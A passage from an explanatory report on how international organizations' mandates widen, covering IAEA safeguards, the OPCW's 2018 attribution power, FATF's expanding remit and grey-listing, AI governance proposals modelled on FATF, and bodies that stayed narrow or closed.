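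Brazil and Egypt are among the states that have not accepted the Additional Protocol. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes treating a voluntary measure as the standard for safeguards. South Africa, which accepted the Protocol in 2002, wants every state to do the same but agrees that it is voluntary. A draft final document for an NPT review conference described the choice as a "sovereign decision" that creates a legal obligation once the Protocol is in force.

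Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol voluntarily for a while, and again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with six powers. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal, Iran told the Agency that it would stop, according to a timeline from the broadcaster KVIA. The inspectors lost the access the Protocol gave them in one of the countries where other governments most wanted them to have it.

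A smaller reform also depended on each state's consent. The Agency had long exempted states with little or no nuclear material from most inspections. In 2005 the Board judged this exemption a weakness and approved a stricter version. In 2024 Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone accepted it, and Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave up their exemptions, but 15 states still had the old terms, according to the IAEA. The Agency can't impose the stricter version on them. It has stopped drawing conclusions about whether they are keeping their commitments, so they lose its assurance that they are complying but face few other consequences.

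The Additional Protocol served the purpose that states had accepted under the NPT, since a promise not to build weapons means little if a government can build them in an undeclared plant. It gave inspectors new ways to check the same promise. Seeking states' consent took time and left gaps in coverage, but it lost hardly any goodwill, and even Russia has a protocol in force.

### The state-level concept

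The next change did not require states to sign a new agreement. Inspectors had applied much the same routine to every reactor of a given type, so they spent much of their time in countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada, which had large civil industries and aroused little suspicion. During the 2000s the Secretariat began to plan its work for each state as a whole, an approach the Agency calls the state-level concept. Analysts look at a country's nuclear industry and technical skills, work out the plausible routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb, and direct inspections to the steps on those routes. They draw on satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments, which can include intelligence.

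Many governments learned gradually of the International Atomic Energy Agency's new approach to safeguards and were unsure what it meant. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) describes states that could not tell whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the "state-level concept" were three names for one thing. They asked which countries the approach would cover, whether the Agency could check so much data, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for everyone else. From 2012, Russia in particular questioned in Board meetings how the Agency used information from third parties.

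That year the General Conference of all members asked for an explanation. The Director General responded with the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), which recommended only that the Board "take note". Members wanted more, and after a year of consultations the IAEA (2014) issued a supplement in which it maintained that the concept stayed within the existing legal framework.

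Russia's ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, responded at a symposium in Vienna that October by repeating the supplement's assurances to the Agency. The Agency had said that the concept was not a substitute for the Additional Protocol, and that it would not use the concept to get the Protocol's information and access from a state that had not accepted the Protocol. It had also said that political considerations would play no part in how it assessed a state, and that it had so far applied customized approaches only to states under integrated safeguards, a lighter regime for countries that have a Protocol and a good record. Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), a blog post that reproduced the speech, highlighted his remarks on intelligence and on an older dispute about "correctness" and "completeness".

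That dispute concerns the word "all" in the 1972 model, which gives the Agency the right and duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Critics read this as a duty to check that the declaration is correct, and they argue that searching for undeclared material requires the Protocol, since otherwise the Protocol would have been unnecessary. The Agency's lawyers reply that it can't cover all the material without asking whether the declaration is complete, and that the Board endorsed this view in the early 1990s. Both points can be true, because an agreement based on the 1972 model may entitle the Agency to ask whether a state is hiding something without entitling its inspectors to go and look. The Protocol supplies that access. The Agency's reading fits the text better, but it leaves the Secretariat to judge a state largely from outside information,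 which Russia objected to.

According to the IAEA's record, Brazil proposed a paragraph based on the supplement at the General Conference of September 2014. The resolution that followed recorded the assurance that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not change the interpretation of existing ones. The Secretariat kept the concept, but its critics had its limits in writing. The Board took note of the supplement, which means it acknowledged the document without approving it, and one delegation at the United Nations welcomed even this limited step.

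This widening was limited. The Agency's purpose and rights of access stayed the same, but its staff gained discretion over where to look and whom to trust, much as UN administrators in Kosovo had gained control without any new tasks. Members risk unequal treatment, which is hard to prove because the Agency keeps its assessments of individual states confidential.

### A convention against one class of weapons

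The OPCW has a simpler purpose, which is to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, check compliance with it and give members a place to consult. The 1993 Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. No group of members is allowed to keep them. The OPCW has three organs: a Conference of all 193 members, an Executive Council of 41, and a Technical Secretariat that employs the inspectors.

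For its first fifteen years the organization mainly inspected chemical factories and monitored governments as they burned or neutralized old weapons. By October 2018 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 96.5 percent of the most dangerous declared weapons, according to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in 2023.

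The Convention also lets the OPCW investigate an alleged attack. One paragraph of the Verification Annex requires investigators to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons, but no clause gives them the task of naming the attacker.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and surrendered its declared stockpile, but chemical attacks continued. From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission determined whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to identify who used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favor, created a joint UN-OPCW team to do that. The team blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. Russia then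 vetoed several attempts to renew the team's mandate, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* recounts, and the team shut down that year.

### The special session of June 2018

Britain looked for a forum without a veto. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that a third of the OPCW's members can call a special session of the Conference, and that more than 64 had backed the request by early June. Under the Convention, the Conference should seek consensus, but after a 24-hour delay it can decide matters of substance by two thirds of the members present and voting. BASIC's *Attributing Chemical Weapons Use* reports that a British minister, Earl Howe, later said stalemate in the Security Council was part of the reason for the new power.

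Opponents proposed five amendments, and each lost by more than fifty votes. On 27 June the British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. That was 77 percent of the votes cast for or against, but Russia pointed out that only 82 of the 193 members had voted in favour. China, India, Iran and South Africa voted against.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) has a Syrian part and a general part. Paragraph 10 tells the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria by "identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The wording closely follows the Verification Annex, but paragraph 10 requires investigators to find out what the Annex describes only as something they might come across. Paragraph 20 allows the Director-General, at any member's request, to help identify the perpetrators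 of an attack on that member's territory.

Russia based its case on the treaty. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of its delegation told the session that the OPCW was a "strictly technical" body that Britain wanted to turn into a "quasi-prosecutory, police, and medical forensics agency". He argued that no state had agreed to this when it joined. He said attribution belonged to the Security Council and the international courts, and the OPCW could take it on only through an amendment under Article XV. After the vote he added that members could not acquire obligations "that they had not undertaken themselves". The Wire's *India Joins Russia in Voting Against West-Backed Move to Expand Powers* reports that India, which has no stake in defending Syria comparable to Russia's, also called the decision tantamount to an amendment.

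Kalamanov did not dwell on what Article XV requires. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it at the amending conference, so Syria could have vetoed a power to investigate Syria. Russia's legal point may still be right, but the veto explains why the majority preferred to reinterpret the treaty, and why a very strict amendment rule can encourage the informal widening of a mandate that it seems to rule out.

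Supporters replied by appealing to the Convention's purpose and the Conference's general powers. The decision cites Article VIII, which empowers the Conference to decide any matter within the Convention's scope, review compliance, and act "to promote its object and purpose". Supporters argued that because the treaty exists to end chemical attacks, identifying the attackers is part of implementing it. The UK government (2023) later called attribution "fundamental to upholding the object and purpose" of the Convention.

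The international lawyer Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the most thorough legal criticism in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He argues that a procedurally correct vote cannot make up for a lack of authority, as the International Court of Justice held in 1996 when the World Health Organization asked it about nuclear weapons. An unwritten power must belong to the same kind of activity as a written one. Peacekeeping met this test for the UN because the Charter already gave it the task of settling disputes. Attribution fails the test, he argues, because inspections concern whether a state has chemical weapons, while blame for an attack concerns its conduct in a war. He concedes that the Conference's own powers are broad enough that it might have set up an investigating body itself. On that view, its mistake was to give the task to the Secretariat, whose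 role is to assist.

Two provisions weaken this argument. One part of the Verification Annex covers investigations of alleged use, so the inspectors' work was never only about possession. And Article VIII(37), which Orakhelashvili quotes, has the Secretariat carry out "those functions delegated to it by the Conference". A court could reasonably have upheld the decision on that basis. But the drafters provided for investigations of use without mentioning culprits, and opponents could reasonably see that omission as deliberate. No court has ruled on the question.

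Orakhelashvili also concedes that naming a culprit is not in itself an enforcement measure and so is not reserved for the Security Council. Russia had supported the same work when the Council controlled it. The change in 2018 was in who could stop that work.

### Budgets and findings

The opponents next contested the funding. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a 2019 budget that included the new work, one vote short of the required two thirds of all members. The decision passed to the full Conference, where the threshold is lower because abstentions do not count. In November the Conference voted 82 to 30 against a Chinese and Russian proposal to have a working group review the plans, and then approved the budget by 99 to 27. It also approved a fund for the necessary computer systems by 94 to 26. Opposition shrank once the work had begun, and the 2020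 budget passed by 106 to 19.

*OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Russia, concluded that Russia had delayed OPCW decisions but had not stopped the work. It credited the two-thirds rule, which prevents any single member from blocking a decision.

The Investigation and Identification Team started in June 2019 and has published five reports.

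| Report | Attack | Chemical | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

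The team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds" to believe, is lower than a criminal court's. It cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. Its reports still had consequences for Syria. When the first one appeared, the team's coordinator said that such attacks could only have followed orders from the higher military command, as The Times of Israel reported. The Trench, a blog on chemical disarmament, noted that the Secretariat had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the Executive Council condemned Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, and, according to HSToday, gave it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote, the first time it had done this to any member.

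Critics attacked the evidence as well as the mandate. In 2018 Kalamanov complained that investigators had never visited Ltamenah or Saraqib and got their samples from the White Helmets, a rescue organization in rebel areas. Orakhelashvili expected the new arrangements to be inefficient because the Secretariat could not enter Syria without permission. The team did produce its first four reports without access to the country, which weakens them.

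The fifth report offers a partial check on the earlier ones. President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the team full access and documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with any of its investigations. According to the OPCW (2026), the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and had laboratories analyze the remains of the gas cylinder. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder near a hospital, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. It also looked for evidence supporting the former government's denials and found none. The method led to a similar conclusion once the team had access to the country, though this does not prove the earlier reports right.

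### The cost in cooperation

Attribution served the Convention's original purpose of ending chemical attacks, but it changed the kind of body the OPCW is. Inspectors who count shells in a warehouse can leave judgment to the member states, but a team that names the air force behind an attack is itself making an accusation. In VCDNP's *Angela Kane Interviewed about OPCW's New Attribution Right* (2018), Kane, formerly the UN's senior disarmament official, called the decision to allow attribution very important and unprecedented for the OPCW, and said that a technical secretariat was moving "into a very political sphere".

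Members soon agreed on little else. The review conference of November 2018 ended without a joint final document, partly because members disagreed over attribution (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). France read out a declaration for 57 states and Russia one for 26. McLeish describes a third, quiet group that saw no way to bridge the gap. The next review conference, in May 2023, also failed to reach consensus, and Britain's representative blamed a small number of states (Roper, 2023, *Statement to the 28th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). That November Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time. Its envoy complained that the organization's "culture of consensus" was long gone (TASS, *Russia sees no point in changing Chemical Weapons Convention, envoy says*).

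The 2018 decision did not cause all of this. Relations had already broken down over Syria and over the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. In April, two months before the vote, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military officers preparing to hack the OPCW's networks from near its headquarters. The OPCW might have kept its consensus if it had declined to name culprits, but governments were using the weapons it existed to abolish, and consensus on those terms would have been worth less. No member has left the Convention.

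The general part of the 2018 decision has had much less effect than the Syrian part. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian violations of the Convention since 2022 and asked the OPCW to help identify the perpetrators. By October 2025 the Secretariat had published three reports on toxic chemicals at the front, none of which identified who had used them. In its *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government urged the OPCW to act on Ukraine's request under its existing mandate. At the same session Russia's representative repeated that any attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention", according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). Russia had held this position through seven years of votes.

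## The Financial Action Task Force and its expiring mandates

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the rules that governments and banks follow against money laundering, the practice of moving criminal earnings through the financial system until they look lawful. It took on new subjects by consensus, whereas the OPCW got its power to name attackers through a contested vote. FATF expanded even though for thirty years it had a fixed term and would have closed if its members had not renewed it.

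G7 leaders created the Task Force at their Paris summit in July 1989. The United Nations had put the world's drug trafficking proceeds at $300 billion in 1987, and traffickers used ordinary banks to move their money. The leaders asked the Task Force to study money laundering techniques, review what governments were already doing and propose further measures by April 1990. It began with sixteen members, including the European Commission, and three full-time staff, according to FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). Thirty years later it had 38 members and a staff of fifty in Paris.

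The Task Force has no founding treaty. Ministers approved its mandate, and FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) states that the mandate is not intended "to create any legal rights or obligations". The US Congressional Research Service (2005) noted that the Task Force could not enforce its guidelines, although it could suspend members that were slow to comply. The Plenary, the meeting of all members, decides by consensus.

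### From drug money to virtual assets

The Task Force's first report, FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990), contained forty recommendations on national laws, the role of banks and cooperation between countries. Under them, governments were to make laundering drug money a crime, but only to consider covering other offenses. In 1996 the Task Force revised the recommendations so that governments had to cover the proceeds of serious crime in general and banks had to report suspicious transactions. This widening beyond drug money had a practical reason, since a banker looking at a suspicious deposit can rarely tell drug money from the proceeds of fraud. A second revision in 2003 listed twenty categories of crime, from corruption to insider trading, and extended the banks' duties to casinos, real estate agents, lawyers and accountants.

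Adding terrorist financing to its mandate was a bigger change for the Task Force. Money laundering rules are about where money came from, but a terrorist's money may be a lawful salary or a donation, so terrorist financing rules are about where it is going. The Task Force made the change at a meeting in Washington in October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington and a month after the Security Council's Resolution 1373. It adopted eight Special Recommendations, on subjects including the freezing of terrorists' assets, informal money transfer networks and charities, and added a ninth in 2004 on couriers who carry cash across borders.

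The third addition concerned the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, mainly because of Iran and North Korea. Ministers first named this financing as an emerging threat in April 2008 (Zagaris 2008, *Financial Action Task Force Issues Revised Mandate for 2008-2012*). In February 2012 the Task Force adopted a narrow recommendation that requires governments to carry out asset freezes ordered by the Security Council. The 2019 anniversary history noted that many of the measures against terrorist financing did not yet apply to weapons financing. In October 2020 the Task Force extended one of them by requiring countries and banks to assess their exposure to weapons financing.

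Virtual assets, such as Bitcoin, came last. The Task Force studied them in 2014, issued guidance and then changed its standards in October 2018. By then the criminals behind the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world, had collected more than $140,000 in bitcoin. In June 2019 the Task Force added detailed requirements for companies that exchange or hold these assets. This addition applied the same purpose to a new channel, so it looks more like adaptation than mandate creep.

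The number of recommendations does not reflect this growth. There were 40 in 1990, 48 after October 2001 and 49 from 2004, but in 2012 the Task Force merged the two sets into 40. As with the IMF's loan conditions, demands can widen while the count stays the same or falls.

The secretariat had three people and could not have driven the early additions to the FATF's mandate, which member governments were willing to make. Presidents come from member governments and choose priorities for their term, subject to the Plenary's approval. Marshall Billingslea, who held the US presidency in 2018–19, listed the virtual asset rules, further work on weapons financing and the end of the FATF's fixed-term mandate among its advances.

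The current mandate also makes later additions easier. Its first task covers money laundering, terrorist financing and "other threats to the integrity of the financial system", an open-ended phrase much like "threat to the peace". Another clause lets members agree on new tasks within the mandate, provided the Task Force has something particular to contribute and does not duplicate work done elsewhere.

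### Nine decisions and no subtraction

The Task Force's fixed terms make it a useful test of the sunset clause, a provision that ends a mandate on a set date unless members renew it. In 2004 its secretariat said the Task Force would continue only if its members agreed it was necessary, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Under Review* (2004). Members repeatedly considered whether it was necessary over thirty years.

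| Decision | Term | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | Report due by April 1990 | Study laundering and propose measures |
| 1990 | One more year | Help members carry out the recommendations |
| June 1991 | At least three years | Four tasks, including members' evaluations of each other |
| 1994 | Five years, to 1999 | Work continued |
| April 1998 | Five years, to 2004 | Build a worldwide network of regional bodies |
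| May 2004 | Eight years, to December 2012 | Terrorist financing confirmed |
| April 2008 | End date unchanged | Weapons financing and new technologies named as threats |
| April 2012 | Eight years, to December 2020 | Weapons financing confirmed |
| April 2019 | Open-ended | All nine tasks of 2012 kept, one added |

No renewal removed a subject or a task. The Task Force did drop some working methods, such as its first system for listing countries, but replaced them with others that served the same purpose. In the renewal text approved in May 2004, reproduced in FATF (2004), members gave the addition of terrorist financing to the mandate as one reason for extending the usual five-year term to eight years. They also warned that the Task Force, which then had 33 members, had "perhaps approached the limit of members". Twenty years later, its ministers welcomed Indonesia as the 40th member.

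The timing of the additions explains much of this. All four came in the middle of a term, so by the time a renewal was due, ministers faced an established practice. To reject terrorism as a subject, they would have had to order the Task Force to stop work that governments had already written into their laws. The renewals did require ministers to put the new subjects in writing, which is more than NATO's parliaments got, but only after the work had begun.

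The clause also left the decision to governments that had little reason to end the Task Force. Membership cost little, the Task Force's rules mostly matched what the larger members wanted at home, and the non-members that bore many of the burdens had no vote on renewal. Any single member could in principle have blocked the consensus, but none did, and in 2019 the ministers agreed unanimously to drop the expiry date. The reason given in FATF (2019) was that the threats were "enduring concerns". This is a fair argument, since crime will not end on a set date, but it could also have been made in 1991. It doesn't explain why members should give up a regular chance to review which subjects the Task Force covers.

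One case can't show how the Task Force would have grown without the clause. Members might have added subjects faster, or the prospect of renewal might have kept the Task Force from making proposals its members would have rejected. But there is no known record of a proposal dropped for that reason, and the Task Force's list of subjects grew in every decade.

Ministers now meet every two years to review priorities. In April 2026 they agreed to concentrate on fraud, according to Lokmat Times' *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through coordinated action* (2026). New Kerala's *Global Ministers Unite Against Illicit Finance, Target Fraud & AI Risks* (2026) adds that they drew attention to scam centers and risks from AI. The standards already covered fraud, so this was a change of emphasis.

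### How listing works

The recommendations are not legally binding, but about 205 countries and territories have committed to following them, most through nine regional bodies modeled on the Task Force. These bodies may attend the Plenary and comment, but only full members take part in consensus decisions. Many governments joined after seeing what happened to countries the Task Force publicly criticized.

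In June 2000 the Task Force published a list of fifteen "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members. They included Russia, Israel, the Philippines and several small island financial centers. The Task Force threatened the Philippines with financial countermeasures unless it passed a money laundering law by 30 September 2001, and its president signed one on 29 September. The Task Force judged the law too weak and set a March 2003 deadline for strengthening it. Congress amended the law days before that deadline, and the country came off the list in 2005.

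The Task Force listed 23 jurisdictions in this way. The IMF and the World Bank objected to the method, and the Task Force agreed not to add countries during a trial of joint assessments with them that began in 2002. This temporary halt was one of the few outside checks on the Task Force that worked. In 2007 the Task Force set up a new review process that also covers members. Turkey went on the resulting list in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

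The review starts with an evaluation, in which experts from other countries check whether a government has the required laws and, since 2013, whether those laws work. Under the rules in force in 2019, a government that fell short on 20 of the 40 recommendations, or did badly enough on the measures of effectiveness, came under review, and the Task Force agreed an action plan with it. Countries still working through their plans appear on what journalists call the grey list. For the worst cases, which are on the black list, the Task Force asks all governments to make their banks apply extra checks and, for North Korea and Iran, countermeasures.

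A bank that handles payments from a country listed by the Task Force faces more paperwork and a greater risk of a fine from its own regulator, so it charges more or stops doing business there. The Task Force can therefore put economic pressure on a country it has no power over, because regulators in New York, London and Frankfurt have power over the banks.

Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Robert Kudrle found in 2009 that international blacklists had no consistent effect on the banking business of tax havens. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 IMF working paper on 89 emerging and developing economies, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of national income. Listed countries often have other troubles that deter investors, and Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method to separate these from the effect of listing, so the figure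 is quite uncertain. Governments behave as if the effect is large. By February 2019 the Task Force had reviewed 81 countries and publicly identified 69, of which 44 had made the required reforms and left the process.

That count measures compliance with the Task Force's demands, not whether laundering fell. The Task Force itself concluded in the 2000s that many countries had taken a "tick-box approach", passing laws that officials did not use. By 2019 its evaluators had not found any country highly effective at preventing people from using companies to hide who owns money.

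Listing has since gained some support in binding law. In March 2019 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2462, which urged all states to follow the recommendations and required them to criminalize financing terrorists even without a link to a specific attack. That requirement had been a Task Force standard before the Council made it binding on every UN member.

### Charities, poor countries and later corrections

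The same mechanism harmed people the rules were not meant to reach. Banks that could not cheaply tell risky clients from safe ones sometimes dropped whole groups of clients, a practice known as de-risking. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the banking authorities reported a decline in correspondent accounts, which local banks hold with large foreign ones to send money abroad. Small Caribbean countries were among the worst affected. The Task Force's rules were only one cause. Banks were also reacting to heavy American fines and low profits in small markets.

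Charities complained that the Special Recommendation of 2001, by calling them "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, encouraged banks and governments to treat all of them as suspect. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Most of the trouble was delayed transfers, higher fees and demands for documents, and closed accounts were less common. Some governments went further. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction but which also let the interior minister suspend the staff of associations under terrorism investigation. When the Task Force grey-listed Turkey ten months later, it urged the government not to disrupt legitimate charities.

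The Task Force gradually changed its standards. In 2016 it deleted the words "particularly vulnerable" from its recommendation on charities. In 2021 it published a review of unintended consequences, which named de-risking, the exclusion of poor people from banking, the undue targeting of charities and the abuse of human rights. In November 2023 it revised that recommendation again so that governments would restrict only charities at risk, and in proportion to that risk. In October 2024 it changed its listing criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and gave the least developed countries more time. In February 2025 it rewrote its first recommendation to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low.

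The critics won real concessions, but the first came fifteen years after the original text, long after banks had built their systems around it. The Task Force corrected how its rules apply, but it still covers charities, terrorism and every other subject it had taken on.

### Borrowing from the Task Force for AI

Several proposals for governing AI cite the Task Force as a model, but they borrow different features. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, borrows the most. It proposes an international organization that would certify countries, not companies, against common standards for AI oversight. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Like the Task Force, the organization would evaluate whole countries and use market access as pressure, but it would rely on a trade ban rather than an indirect effect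 on banks.

In the foreword to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies, the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, argue that the choice of institution matters less than the functions it performs. The function they take from the Task Force and from the civil aviation and nuclear agencies is setting common standards and getting countries to apply them consistently.

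In an October 2026 article in IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD, which houses the Task Force's secretariat in Paris, presents the Task Force as an example of acting quickly. She recalls that governments created it without waiting for the perfect institutional fit, and wants them to start from what an AI body needs to do and then give it the expertise and budget. She wants the body to deal with AI's impact on people as well as dangerous capabilities, and criticizes the Security Council's peace and security mandate as too narrow for the subject. Her proposal includes no expiry date, and the body's remit would be broad from the start.

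## Bodies that stayed narrow, shrank or closed

Writers on mandate creep focus on the Security Council, NATO, the IMF and a few other bodies because those bodies' mandates widened. These cases show how mandates widen but not how often. Few people have reason to write about the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, which dates from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 and still deals with shipping on one river, and bodies that closed get even less attention. Choosing cases by how they turned out is a mistake researchers call selecting on the outcome. They can avoid it by starting from a list of organizations compiled without regard to what became of them.

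### How often bodies take on new subjects

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, followed 76 organizations year by year from 1950 to 2010 and recorded how many of 25 policy areas each one handled. They classed 32 as general-purpose because their founding documents set open-ended goals, such as the European Union's "ever closer union". They classed the other 44 as task-specific because their documents spelled out a particular problem.

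Between their founding and 2010, the general-purpose bodies added an average of 6.2 policy areas, and the task-specific ones added about one. At their annual rates, the general-purpose bodies added one area every five or six years, and the task-specific bodies added one about every 45 years. The task-specific rate is the closest thing to a base rate for mandate creep, and it is low. Growth in the general-purpose bodies mostly isn't creep, because the founders left their purposes open.

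The measure is coarse, however. It counts new subjects but not more intrusive ways of handling old ones, so the IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear sites would hardly show up in it. An average of one could also hide many bodies that added nothing and a few that added a lot. The 76 bodies include the UN, NATO, the IMF and the IAEA, but not the OPCW or the Financial Action Task Force.

Hooghe and colleagues attribute the difference to what the members have in common. Governments that share a religion, a region, a legal tradition or a type of regime trust each other enough to sign an open-ended agreement. Governments that share little can still cooperate if the agreement specifies the problem in detail. In the *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019), the researchers tested this against rival explanations. Open-ended wording had the largest effect on later growth,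 even after they controlled for the members' wealth, size and foreign policy differences. Domination by one powerful member did not reliably predict growth across the 76 bodies, so the US Treasury's influence on IMF lending may not be typical.

The UN fits the theory worst. Its founding document is open-ended, but the model's average probability of that is 13 percent, given how little the members have in common. The Security Council's history is therefore a poor guide to what a body with a closely specified task will do.

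### Closing and idling

International organizations close more often than their reputation suggests. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) sampled 150 organizations from a list of 534 going back to 1815, balancing the sample by region and subject and making sure to include prominent bodies such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 of the 150 still existed, 36 had closed, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had merged into another organization.

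Most of the organizations that died were small. Only four had more than 50 staff: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council and an obscure bureau for informatics. In the statistical models, staff size was the only factor that consistently predicted death. Debre and Dijkstra think that large secretariats can fend off threats to their existence, but they acknowledge that governments may simply put more staff into the bodies they value. The staff data are also weakest for the dead organizations, and the researchers counted a body as small when they found no sign of a sizable staff.

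Their results on mandates are less firm. Task-specific bodies became more likely to die as they aged, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of seven models. Bodies with vague mandates seemed to last longer, but that result was not statistically significant. If both patterns are real, narrow bodies disappear faster than broad ones, and looking only at survivors would overstate how often mandates widen. Treaty clauses that provided for amendment or expiry made no measurable difference to survival, which fits the Task Force's thirty years of renewals.

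A body can also stop making progress without closing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organizations meant to promote free trade among their members. She classed about 52 percent as alive, 10 percent as dead and nearly 38 percent as "zombies", which still met although their members traded less with each other than their size and distance apart would predict. She attributed the differences mainly to the quality and independence of the organizations' staff.

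Gray's measure does not count what an organization achieves outside its original purpose. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate the region's economies, did little for trade but sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990 and became a respected peacekeeper. On her measure, a body like this can count as a zombie while its mandate is widening. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray treats change as a separate state, alongside life, stagnation, and decline or death.

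### The Trusteeship Council

None of these datasets shows why a particular body stayed within its limits. The Trusteeship Council is the clearest case of a body that finished its work. The UN Charter set it up to supervise trust territories, which were former colonies of Germany, Italy and Japan that UN members governed until the territories were ready to rule themselves. According to the United Nations, there were 11 trust territories under seven governments.

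The UN Charter gave the Trusteeship Council broad aims, including political, economic, social and educational progress, but limited the places where it could pursue them. Governments could volunteer their other colonies for supervision, but none did. The Charter also divided the seats equally between countries that governed trust territories and countries that did not, so the Trusteeship Council was of little use to anyone who wanted to press the colonial powers harder. From 1961 the opponents of colonialism worked mainly through a General Assembly committee instead, so nobody had to stretch the Trusteeship Council's mandate.

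The last trust territory, Palau, became independent in October 1994. The United Nations' short official account, *Trusteeship Council*, records that the Council had already dropped its duty to meet every year and that it suspended operations on 1 November. The Council still formally exists. In the record of the *Security Council 3455th meeting* (1994), one speaker argued that an idle body would cost almost nothing and that members should "think twice" before amending the Charter to abolish it.

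In 1997 Secretary-General Kofi Annan suggested making the Trusteeship Council a trustee for the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. In 2005 world leaders agreed instead that the chapter on the Council should be deleted from the UN Charter. Governments have not amended the Charter to do either. The Council's old function returned in 1999, when the Security Council used its own powers to put UN officials in charge of Kosovo and East Timor.

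### COCOM

Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It began work in Paris around the start of 1950 and had no treaty. Its members kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and any member could block an exception for a listed item.

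COCOM did have an open-ended criterion, because almost any advanced product can be "strategic". The United States usually wanted a longer list, and the allies, who sold more to the East, wanted a shorter one. During the Korean War the members applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra controls in 1957 and others followed. In the early 1980s Washington tried to stop its allies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. They refused, and President Ronald Reagan lifted his sanctions within the year. The lists grew and shrank for four decades, and the allies' commercial interests were the main limit on their growth.

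After the Soviet Union collapsed, COCOM's members wanted to trade with the countries it had been set up to restrain, so they dissolved it on 31 March 1994. Two years later they joined Russia and several other former targets in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and sensitive technology. It targets no particular country and leaves each government to make its own export decisions. Debre and Dijkstra counted 42 members but only 13 staff. The Arrangement's purpose, international security and stability, is much wider than COCOM's, and in 2013 its members added some surveillance software to the controls. But no member can veto another's sale, so it has less power than COCOM had.

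### UNMOVIC

The Security Council created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 to finish disarming Iraq. China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained from the vote. UNMOVIC's mandate covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons.

UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, had shown that governments can misuse a narrow mandate without widening it. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Governments had lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors. The Security Council made UNMOVIC's inspectors UN employees, which gave the United States and other governments less influence over them.

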